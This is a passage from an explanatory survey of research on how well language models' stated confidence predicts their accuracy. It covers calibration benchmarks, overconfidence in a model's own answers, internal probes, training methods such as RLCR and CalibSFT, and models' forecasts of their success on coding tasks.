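The best Brier score was 0.103 and the worst 0.367. The last five models in the table did worse than the guessing baseline of 0.1875. The last column is a fairer comparison, because a random guesser is right only a quarter of the time and these models were right on 55% to 69% of the questions. A model can beat the score in that column only if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Twelve of the fifteen models beat it, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

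Stated confidence might still separate right answers from wrong ones in the three models that failed, since large miscalibration can hide this, as with Model C in the earlier example. That is unlikely for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose accuracy hardly changed with its stated confidence.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 as better calibrated. That ranking is weak evidence, because the two models' Brier scores differ only after the third decimal place. The contrast is clearer between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had almost the same accuracy but Brier scores of 0.145 and 0.213.

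Newer models usually did better than older ones in the same family. Claude Opus, for example, improved from 0.191 (version 4.1) to 0.149 (4.5) and 0.103 (4.6). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was an exception, coming last despite being one of the newest Google models tested. More reasoning helped GPT-5 only up to a point. It scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort.

The mix of categories probably makes discrimination look easier than it is on ordinary questions. A model can do well by recognising the category, for example by stating nearly 100% on arithmetic and 25% on unknowable facts. The volunteer got 88% of the arithmetic questions right, 92% of the spatial ones, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable ones. Someone with the same results who gave each category's accuracy as their confidence on every question in it would have a Brier score of 0.157,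 without separating right answers from wrong ones within any category.

The human comparison rests on one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The paper's figures for this volunteer are inconsistent, because the four category results average 66%, not 70.5%. With only 200 questions, an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

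### Confidence in a model's own answers

Models may be overconfident partly because they are judging their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this by showing models a question with an answer and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared as the model's own reply in one version and in the user's message in the other.

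Six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters took the test on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. On average, they were 18.1 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as their own when they stated a percentage, and 26.8 points more confident when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The gap was 15.8 points for P(True), the probability a model assigns to the word "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. Gaps differed greatly between models. With stated percentages, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 1.5 points and Qwen3 30B had one of 35.4. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested, had gaps of 7.6 to 22.2 points, depending on the method.

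On MMLU, the researchers presented all four options in turn as the model's answer, including options it would never have chosen. This could exaggerate the effect, but they also found average gaps of 7.5 to 19.6 points on a version without options. They recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, which requires no retraining. Some excess confidence remains, though. Confidence in the four options should sum to 100%, but the average sums were about 135% to 243% when the answers were presented as the user's, compared with 198% to 315% when they were presented as the model's.

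### Confidence and difficulty

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested how overconfidence changes with difficulty, using eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and six sets of questions. They registered their analysis plan in advance. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

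Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a question set in which they could vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have reached, and asks the model to guess their age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability for each guess. The models' stated probability averaged 34.2% for the one-year range, where the correct figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year range, where it was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than it should have.

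The correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.48 for the other six. Some of this advantage may come from memory, because the researchers found strong signs that Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had used specific values from the life tables in about 71% of their responses. The hard-easy effect remained when they excluded responses with any such signs.

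LifeEval also makes difficulty easy to see, because each question states the range. Models' confidence can be much less reliable when they have to judge difficulty themselves. GPT-4o stated 79.4% confidence on reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, and got 93.1% right. On logic puzzles from the law school admission test, it stated 85.6% confidence but got only 36.1% right, so a user who relied on stated confidence to choose which set to delegate would have chosen the puzzles.

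### A signal inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for this information in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. In one model, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

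Miao and Ungar fitted a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04 in every layer of the model. They conclude that the model has usable information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect.

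A right angle alone does not prove that the two signals are unrelated. If the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the activations have covariance matrix Σ, the covariance between the probes' outputs is

*w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₂

This can be large even when *w*₁ᵀ*w*₂, which determines the angle, is zero, because activations often vary together. The angle also depends on how one finds the directions. When Miao and Ungar instead compared average activations for high and low values of each quantity, the cosine was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same response. The prompt for the combined task asked for the rating before the solution, so the negative figure may not apply to confidence stated after an answer.

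To test whether the internal signal could improve the reports, the researchers used the first probe to estimate the chance of success on each question, then adjusted the activations so that the model's stated confidence would match that estimate. On a set of maths problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers averaged 50 confidence reports per question, so a single report could be less accurate.

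A user who can read the activations could also ignore the model's stated confidence and rely on the probe. Fitting a probe requires checked answers, just as recalibration does, and users of most commercial models can't access activations. The probe also reads the activations before the model starts to answer, so it estimates how hard the question is for the model, not whether a particular answer is right.

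### Token probabilities and repeated answers

An internal signal that takes less compute is the probability a model assigns to the tokens, or word fragments, of its answer. In the maths test by Miao and Ungar, this signal had an ECE of 0.684 to 0.750, far worse than that of stated confidence. Other comparisons favour token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found that the results disagree partly because token probabilities depend on the text before the answer, and researchers choose different texts.

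Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured token probability. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.757 when it followed the full prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 model and question-set combinations, this change clearly reversed which signal was better. A claim that one signal is better than the other therefore means little unless it includes the exact prompt.

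Users without access to token probabilities can ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on factual questions. Agreement in meaning between repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.700 for stated confidence. A signal based on the first-token probabilities of a single answer did best, at 0.820.

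Agreement among a model's repeated answers doesn't show that they are right if the model makes the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who put each question to a model 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often and was slightly more accurate. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, so agreement may become less useful as models reason more.

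Stated confidence did much better than agreement in a small test of two newer models. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash the same trivia questions and kept 99 for analysis. The table compares the two models' AUROC figures with those for the smaller models.

| | Stated confidence | Token probability | Agreement of repeated answers |
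|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models (Kim and Kang) | 0.702 | 0.549 to 0.757 | not tested |
| Three open models (*The First Token Knows*) | 0.700 | 0.820 (first token) | 0.793 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Meyer and colleagues) | 0.937 | not tested | 0.790 |
| DeepSeek Flash (Meyer and colleagues) | 0.956 | not tested | 0.765 |

The two high figures for stated confidence are promising but uncertain, because Claude made only eight errors and DeepSeek nine. Agreement was also at a disadvantage because it used only three extra answers per question. But asking more often might not have exposed two of Claude's errors and four of DeepSeek's, because all three extra answers repeated the mistake.

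In the same study, automatic marking had rejected three correct answers from Claude and four from DeepSeek. Such errors can make a model look overconfident, because a correct answer given with high confidence is counted as a confident mistake. The researchers rechecked only answers marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answers marked correct.

The wording of the prompt also affects stated confidence. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers with an equivalent prompt, 4% to 9% of the confidence reports moved from one side of an 80% cut-off to the other. Users should therefore use the same wording each time.

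### Newer models and harder questions

Stated confidence seems to separate right answers from wrong ones less well on maths than on trivia. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three sets of maths problems. The AUROC can be much higher when a model states its confidence after answering rather than before. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.500 on maths, no better than chance, when it stated its confidence before solving the problem, and 0.791 when it did so afterwards. The gain was modest for factual recall, where writing out an answer adds little new information.

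In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on tasks closer to office work. Each model answered 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. When the folder contained only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, and 82.9% of them were right. The table shows the results for the full folder, where the models had to find the relevant documents among many others.

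| Stated confidence | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: share right | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 81 | 89% | 118 | 81% |
| 80–89% | 26 | 65% | 3 | 33% |
| 60–79% | 5 | 100% | 2 | 0% |
| Below 60% | 6 | 17% | 0 | – |

Treating answers in the same row as ties gives an AUROC of about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the payoffs used earlier, delegating only the answers in the top row, rather than all of them, would raise a user's net gain per question from 5.55 to 5.95 with Fable 5 and from 5.39 to 5.61 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models' reports help this user, but GPT-5.6 Sol expressed doubt so rarely that most of its errors remained in the top row.

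These are rough estimates from few questions, and the automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format. A version of the grader that accepted more formats changed 46 marks across the six models and two conditions, all from wrong to right, so the models are probably less overconfident than the table shows.

The gap was much larger on unsolved problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3%. Choosing problems this way favors those whose difficulty the model underestimates, which makes overconfidence more likely.

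### What recalibration can repair

Uniform overconfidence is the easiest fault to correct, because it leaves the AUROC unchanged. Some of the extra confidence that models have in their own answers may be uniform. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the increase was largest for a group of wrong answers. The models' confidence in these answers was close to 0% when they were presented as the user's, but up to 60% when they were presented as the model's own. Raising confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones makes the two harder to separate, and recalibration cannot fix that. Presenting the answer as the user's when asking for a confidence score might help, though the study measured calibration and Brier scores, not AUROC.

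Users can correct for the hard-easy effect only if they can tell which kind of task the model is doing. GPT-4o stated similar confidence on reading questions and logic puzzles, but its confidence was too low on the reading questions and too high on the puzzles, so a single correction would not work for both. Separate corrections could fix the average confidence on each task, but they would not help the user pick out the 36% of logic puzzles that GPT-4o got right unless its confidence also differed between right and wrong answers on those puzzles.

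Recalibration helps least when a model reports nearly the same confidence for every answer. A user could learn to read GPT-5.6 Sol's "98%" as 83% when the folder contains only relevant documents, but 83% is just the model's accuracy in that setting. The same applies to small models that state near-maximum confidence on almost everything.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 got 53% of 554 placements right in an image-based task, while its token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%. Temperature scaling lowered the average confidence to 53% and the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157, but confidence still separated right placements from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.644 before scaling and 0.623 after. The Brier score after scaling was 0.271, whereas assigning 53% confidence to every placement would have scored 0.249 (lower is better). A user would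 therefore have done slightly better by ignoring the token probabilities and relying on the average success rate.

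## Does training make stated confidence reliable on new tasks?

Training can teach a model that states 95% on nearly everything to state different numbers on right and wrong answers. Recalibration can't, because it changes only how a user reads the model's reports. Several teams have shown that training does this on questions similar to those it used. Other kinds of question are a harder test, and one that matters more for a trust model, because a user with hundreds of checked answers in a domain can recalibrate the reports there without retraining the model.

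### How researchers train a model to report its confidence

One method is to estimate how confident the model should be and then fine-tune it (train it further on examples) to state that number. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B answer each training question ten times and measured how many answers agreed. They then checked how often answers with that level of agreement were right. If unanimous answers were right 80% of the time, the model learned to state about 80% on such questions. When they skipped this step and trained GPT-4.1 mini on raw agreement, its AUROC hardly changed, but its ECE was 0.23 to 0.40 instead of 0.04 to 0.08, because its answers agreed with each other more often than they were right.

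Reinforcement learning needs no target number. The model answers, states its confidence and receives a reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use a logarithmic reward. For a stated confidence *q*, the reward is log(*q*) if the answer is right and log(1 − *q*) if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

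*p* log(*q*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

Its slope, *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = *p*, so this is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. The table shows the calculation for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
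| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

A model that overstates its chance of being right by 20 points scores slightly better when its answer is right and much worse when it is wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer given with 100% confidence would be infinite, so the researchers cap it.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the Brier score for each confidence level the model could state, from 0% to 100%, and weights each score by the probability that the model would state that level. If an answer is wrong and the model would state 90% with probability 0.8 and 20% with probability 0.2, the loss is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.656. Training reduces this loss by making the model more likely to state 20%. The method needs only one answer per question, and 2,000 questions were enough for training.

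*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on its answers and its stated confidence together. If the Brier score were the only reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The paper's method, RLCR, therefore gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that truthfully states its chance *p* of being right then gets *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. That is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, and 0 for the deliberately wrong answer.

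### Results in familiar and unfamiliar domains

The table compares these methods before and after training. The figures for new domains are simple averages over two to six question sets not used for training.

| | ECE, training domain | ECE, new domains | AUROC, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues (Llama 3 8B) | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.37 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.65 |
| Li and colleagues (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
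| Damani and colleagues (Qwen2.5 7B) | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Steyvers and colleagues (GPT-4.1 mini) | 0.59 → 0.06 | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.65 → 0.70 |

These results make a good case for training. Calibration in new domains improved on average in all four studies, and so did discrimination, which no increasing recalibration map could have improved. In the study by Damani and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, raised the ECE in new domains from 0.40 to 0.46, whereas RLCR roughly halved it with no loss of accuracy. A developer who already plans to train a model with reinforcement learning has little reason to leave out the confidence term.

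After training, calibration error is still three to ten times as large in new domains as in the training domain, and the averages hide some failures. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained their model on trivia. Its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but stayed at about 0.29 on commonsense questions. Steyvers and colleagues trained on academic, mathematical and trivia questions, and ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. ConfTuner reduced the ECE of Ministral 8B from 0.28 to 0.18 on one set of reasoning questions, but the model's ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones remained close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.51.

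Other comparisons show that good calibration in one domain predicts little about calibration in another. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), RLCR calibrated code answers as well as the paper's own method did, but only when RLCR had trained on code. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* found that training on true correctness lost its advantage over other methods when the questions changed from trivia to biomedicine.

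A separate model that judges the answers may transfer better. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a companion model trained on mathematics remained well calibrated on factual questions, and its lead over methods that train the answering model grew. Li and colleagues used their trained Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers, which reduced the average ECE from 0.164 for GPT-4o's own reports to 0.097. This approach is useful for people who can't retrain a commercial model, though it isn't self-assessment. However, RLCR had a higher AUROC in new domains than any of the separate classifiers that Damani and colleagues trained.

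Training a model to express confidence in one form may not improve how it expresses confidence in another. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini to state its confidence as a percentage, and to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on either task alone did not improve the other. Training on both gave better calibrated percentages in new domains than training on percentages alone, with an ECE of 0.15 instead of 0.18 on medical questions and 0.15 instead of 0.20 on legal ones.

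### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation for this uneven transfer. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics always differed from the training topics. For example, a model might train on law and physics and be tested on history and philosophy. The prediction was a number that a linear probe read from the model's activations, not a percentage the model stated in words.

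With fixed options, the researchers could read the exact probability that a model gave to each one. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability of the right option. They defined consistency as how far the probabilities concentrate on a single option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log(*M*)

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

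Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the test topics, though some of the gain may come from using a probe instead of the models' verbal statements. On the academic and medical questions, the trained predictions correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, the correlations were 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy, and the same model's correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

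The likely reason is that the arithmetic test was close to the training data. The models had trained on easy addition and harder multiplication, and the test was easy multiplication. The training data had nothing as similar to ophthalmology, one of the medical test topics. When the researchers asked the arithmetic-trained models academic and medical questions, the predictions followed consistency again. Across 38,581 individual test questions, predictions were closer to consistency and further from accuracy when the question was less like the training questions.

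The models' predictions also began to follow consistency early in training. Later, on academic and medical subjects, the models predicted their accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but their predictions on the test topics stayed closer to consistency. Yax and colleagues compare this later skill to that of an outside observer who has watched the model work and knows which topics it is good at. In effect, the model learns its track record on each topic, which is a less reliable guide when the topic changes.

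The researchers retrained the models with the probe in the middle of the network to test whether the consistency signal came only from the answer probabilities at the model's output. The predictions still followed consistency, but on arithmetic they mostly lost their especially close match to accuracy. Consistency therefore seems to be the simpler signal for a model to learn, and it is available on any question.

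It has one serious gap, which three questions with four options each can illustrate.

| | Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 |
| The model has learned a misconception | 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 |
| The model is unsure | 40% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.04 |

If a model's stated confidence follows its consistency, it will rightly be low when the model's answers vary, but it will be equally high for consistent right answers and consistent wrong ones. Qwen3.5 9B consistently chose the same wrong option on many medical questions. Where its accuracy was close to zero, the trained prediction was often far too high, and it never fell below 25%, the level of a random guess. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may learn false statements from its training text as firmly as true ones,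 leaving no internal difference between them.

Such errors damage a trust model more when they are more common, and their frequency can change between domains while the reports stay the same. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions consistently in a familiar domain and gets 60 of those 75 right. When it reports high confidence, its success rate is 0.80, above the delegation threshold of 0.75 used earlier. In a new domain it again answers 75 of 100 consistently but gets only 45 of them right. Its success rate there is 0.60, so each delegated task nets the user 3.50 on average instead of 5.50. Doing the task personally would net 5.

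This may also be why training made calibration worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions target widespread misconceptions. Steyvers and colleagues set the confidence targets by how often the model's answers agreed, so a misconception repeated ten times received the same high target as a correct answer repeated as often. This explanation is a guess, because the ECE does not show whether the model's stated confidence on TruthfulQA was too high or too low.

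Yax and colleagues tested small models that were compressed to save memory and answered without reasoning. A larger model that reasons first might notice some errors that a quick answer would repeat. Still, their result is hard to attribute to a poor training target, because they trained the models on true accuracy and the models learned consistency instead.

### Models that start near maximum confidence

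Training also depends on low-confidence examples, and many models produce very few. Cacioli (2026) encountered this problem in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, an experiment on Gemma 3 4B with a preregistered plan and stopping rules. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and got 57.2% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance, although a linear probe on its activations reached 0.805.

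Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 training questions ten times and turned the number of right answers into a target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Because the target counts right answers rather than matching ones, it is low when the model repeats the same wrong answer. But Cacioli followed a registered plan to keep only the questions on which the model's most frequent answer was right, to avoid training the model on false statements. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by stating 95% every time.

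The registered experiment failed, and the rules set beforehand required stopping. The AUROC fell to 0.509, the share of near-maximum confidence reports rose to 98.4%, and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points.

Cacioli then put the discarded questions back and trained again, which was not part of the plan. This time the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with randomly shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the gain came from the match between questions and targets. The trained model's stated confidence was nearly always either 5% or 95%. Answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time and answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, so both confidence levels were too extreme by 17 to 18 points. On MMLU, which the training had not included, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

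The rescue is less valuable to a user than the AUROC suggests, because accuracy on trivia still fell to 49.7%. With the payoffs used earlier, delegating an answer at 95% nets 5.21, compared with 5 for doing the task personally. About half the answers fall in this group, so the user gains about 0.10 per question. The evidence is also limited to one small model and a single training run, and the change was made after seeing the first result, so the rescue needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

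Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty, as Wang and colleagues show. A model learns only from the reports it actually makes, and the three reasoning models in their study rarely stated less than 50%. They call this starting distribution the confidence prior. For each possible report *i*, the size of the push that training gives it is

probability of report *i* × (average reward for report *i* − average reward overall)

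Suppose that an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 95% with probability 0.99 and 50% with probability 0.01. With the Brier reward, the average reward is −0.4525 for stating 95% and −0.25 for stating 50%. The push towards 50% is the probability of stating it times its advantage over the model's average reward, which is 0.01 × 0.2005, or about 0.002. If the model used both reports equally often, the push would be about 25 times as strong. ConfTuner updates every possible report on every question, so it doesn't depend on which reports are sampled. But the gradient of its loss has the same form, so the probabilities of rare reports still change slowly.

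Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR and tested it on two sets of maths problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and its own score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. On a question with a 70% success rate, a right answer gets 0.85 and a wrong one 0.35, so the targets average 0.70 across the 50 answers. The researchers then draw the same number of examples for each target value, so that low confidence is no longer rare. They train the model to state low confidence on its wrong answers but not to imitate the reasoning that led to them.

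| Qwen3 8B | ECE, maths | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, maths | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

All the training was on maths. The combination did best in every column, and CalibSFT also improved average calibration and discrimination for the four other reinforcement learning methods the team tried. Yet with all five methods, the ECE on other subjects was between 0.17 and 0.19. CalibSFT alone made the model better calibrated on those subjects but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

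### Before carrying the reports into a new domain

Users should not assume that a system trained to be calibrated is calibrated in every domain. They need to check its answers in the new domain, and the high-confidence answers are the most informative ones to check first because repeated errors can go unnoticed there. Exposing a failure takes far fewer checks than ruling one out. If 30 of 50 high-confidence answers are right, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 0.46 to 0.72, so delegating at a threshold of 0.75 is a mistake. If 40 of the 50 are right, the interval runs from 0.67 to 0.89, which includes the threshold, so the result is inconclusive. At the same success rate, the user would need about 300 checked answers to bring the lower end above 0.75.

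The check should also include some low-confidence answers, to show whether stated confidence still helps sort tasks in this domain. If the model rarely states low confidence, even on tasks known to be hard, it may have carried over its earlier default level of confidence.

A model's confidence reports are probably better on questions that resemble the training questions, but users of commercial models usually can't see those questions. A developer who can see them could measure how far new topics are from them, as Yax and colleagues did, and run more checks on the distant topics. The test should also collect confidence in the form the trust model will use, since skill at stating percentages did not carry over to comparing two tasks.

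Training lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia in both of Cacioli's experiments, so the user also needs a new success rate, as after any update. Until the checks are done, the safer estimate for a task in the new domain is the success rate on whatever answers someone has already checked there, without adjusting for the model's stated confidence.

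## Do models judge their own abilities and finished work fairly?

People who hand work to an AI agent usually want to know what it can do, whether it will complete a particular task, and how good the result is, as well as how confident it is in a single answer. Models misjudge their abilities, their chances of success and the quality of their work, but not always in their own favour. Recent models seem to describe their general abilities too modestly, yet models overestimate their chances on hard tasks and often rate work more highly when it appears to be their own.

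### General abilities

Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally includes the answer. The models named the right family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not the version or the tier (whether they were one of the developer's small, cheap models or one of its large, capable ones).

The models were no better at estimating their own abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, even though Fable 5.2 is one of the two top models on the index and Haiku 5.5 belongs to Anthropic's smallest tier. Recent models generally underestimated their scores.

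Variengien then gave models web access and a coding environment so that they could test themselves, but the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from models that worked out when their training data ended, concluded that they must have been released after that date, and inferred their ability from this rather than from their test results.

A possible explanation is that models learn about their own abilities mainly from text about earlier models. Training on huge numbers of hard tasks makes a model more capable but seems to teach it little about that capability. If so, self-descriptions will lag furthest behind when models improve fastest, and the small gaps in the self-scored profiles of older GPT models would be weak evidence about current ones. Variengien presents these as quick experimental results, so the direction of the error is more credible than its size.

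A model may have some sense of which questions it can answer even if it can't say how capable it is overall. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests whether models can use their own confidence to make better choices, as researchers do with animals, and doesn't rely on what models say about themselves. Frontier models released since early 2024 used their confidence increasingly well, but the ability was still limited.

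### Forecasts before a coding task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and had them attempt the tasks in separate runs. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher estimates on tasks they could solve than on tasks they couldn't. More capable models did not generally forecast better. Only the Claude family showed a trend towards less overconfidence and a better ability to tell which tasks they could solve.

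The researchers switched off extended reasoning in this test, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its forecast. The results therefore describe quick estimates, which may be worse than those a model could give after more reasoning.

A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine work contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, so with a chance of success *p* the average profit was

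*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

and accepting paid only if *p* was above 0.5. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn $0.50 per contract. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in view.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had mainly become more cautious about acting on its estimates. Its stated chance of success had fallen only a little, and it was no better at telling tasks it could do from tasks it couldn't. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, so their losses came from the estimates. A model's willingness to accept a costly contract can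 therefore match its ability better than the percentage it states.

In a third experiment, ten models worked on 500 software repairs and estimated their chance of success after every tool call, such as opening a file or running a test. Only four models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting their work than at the first step, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

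### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared these stages in more detail. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs that change 107 lines of code on average. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read files and search the code but not run tests.

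Before the work began, the estimating agent saw only the task and the code. During the work, it saw the attempt so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the changes meant to solve the task). In a variant of this last stage, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
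| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate at 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate at 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Average estimate at 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate of the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
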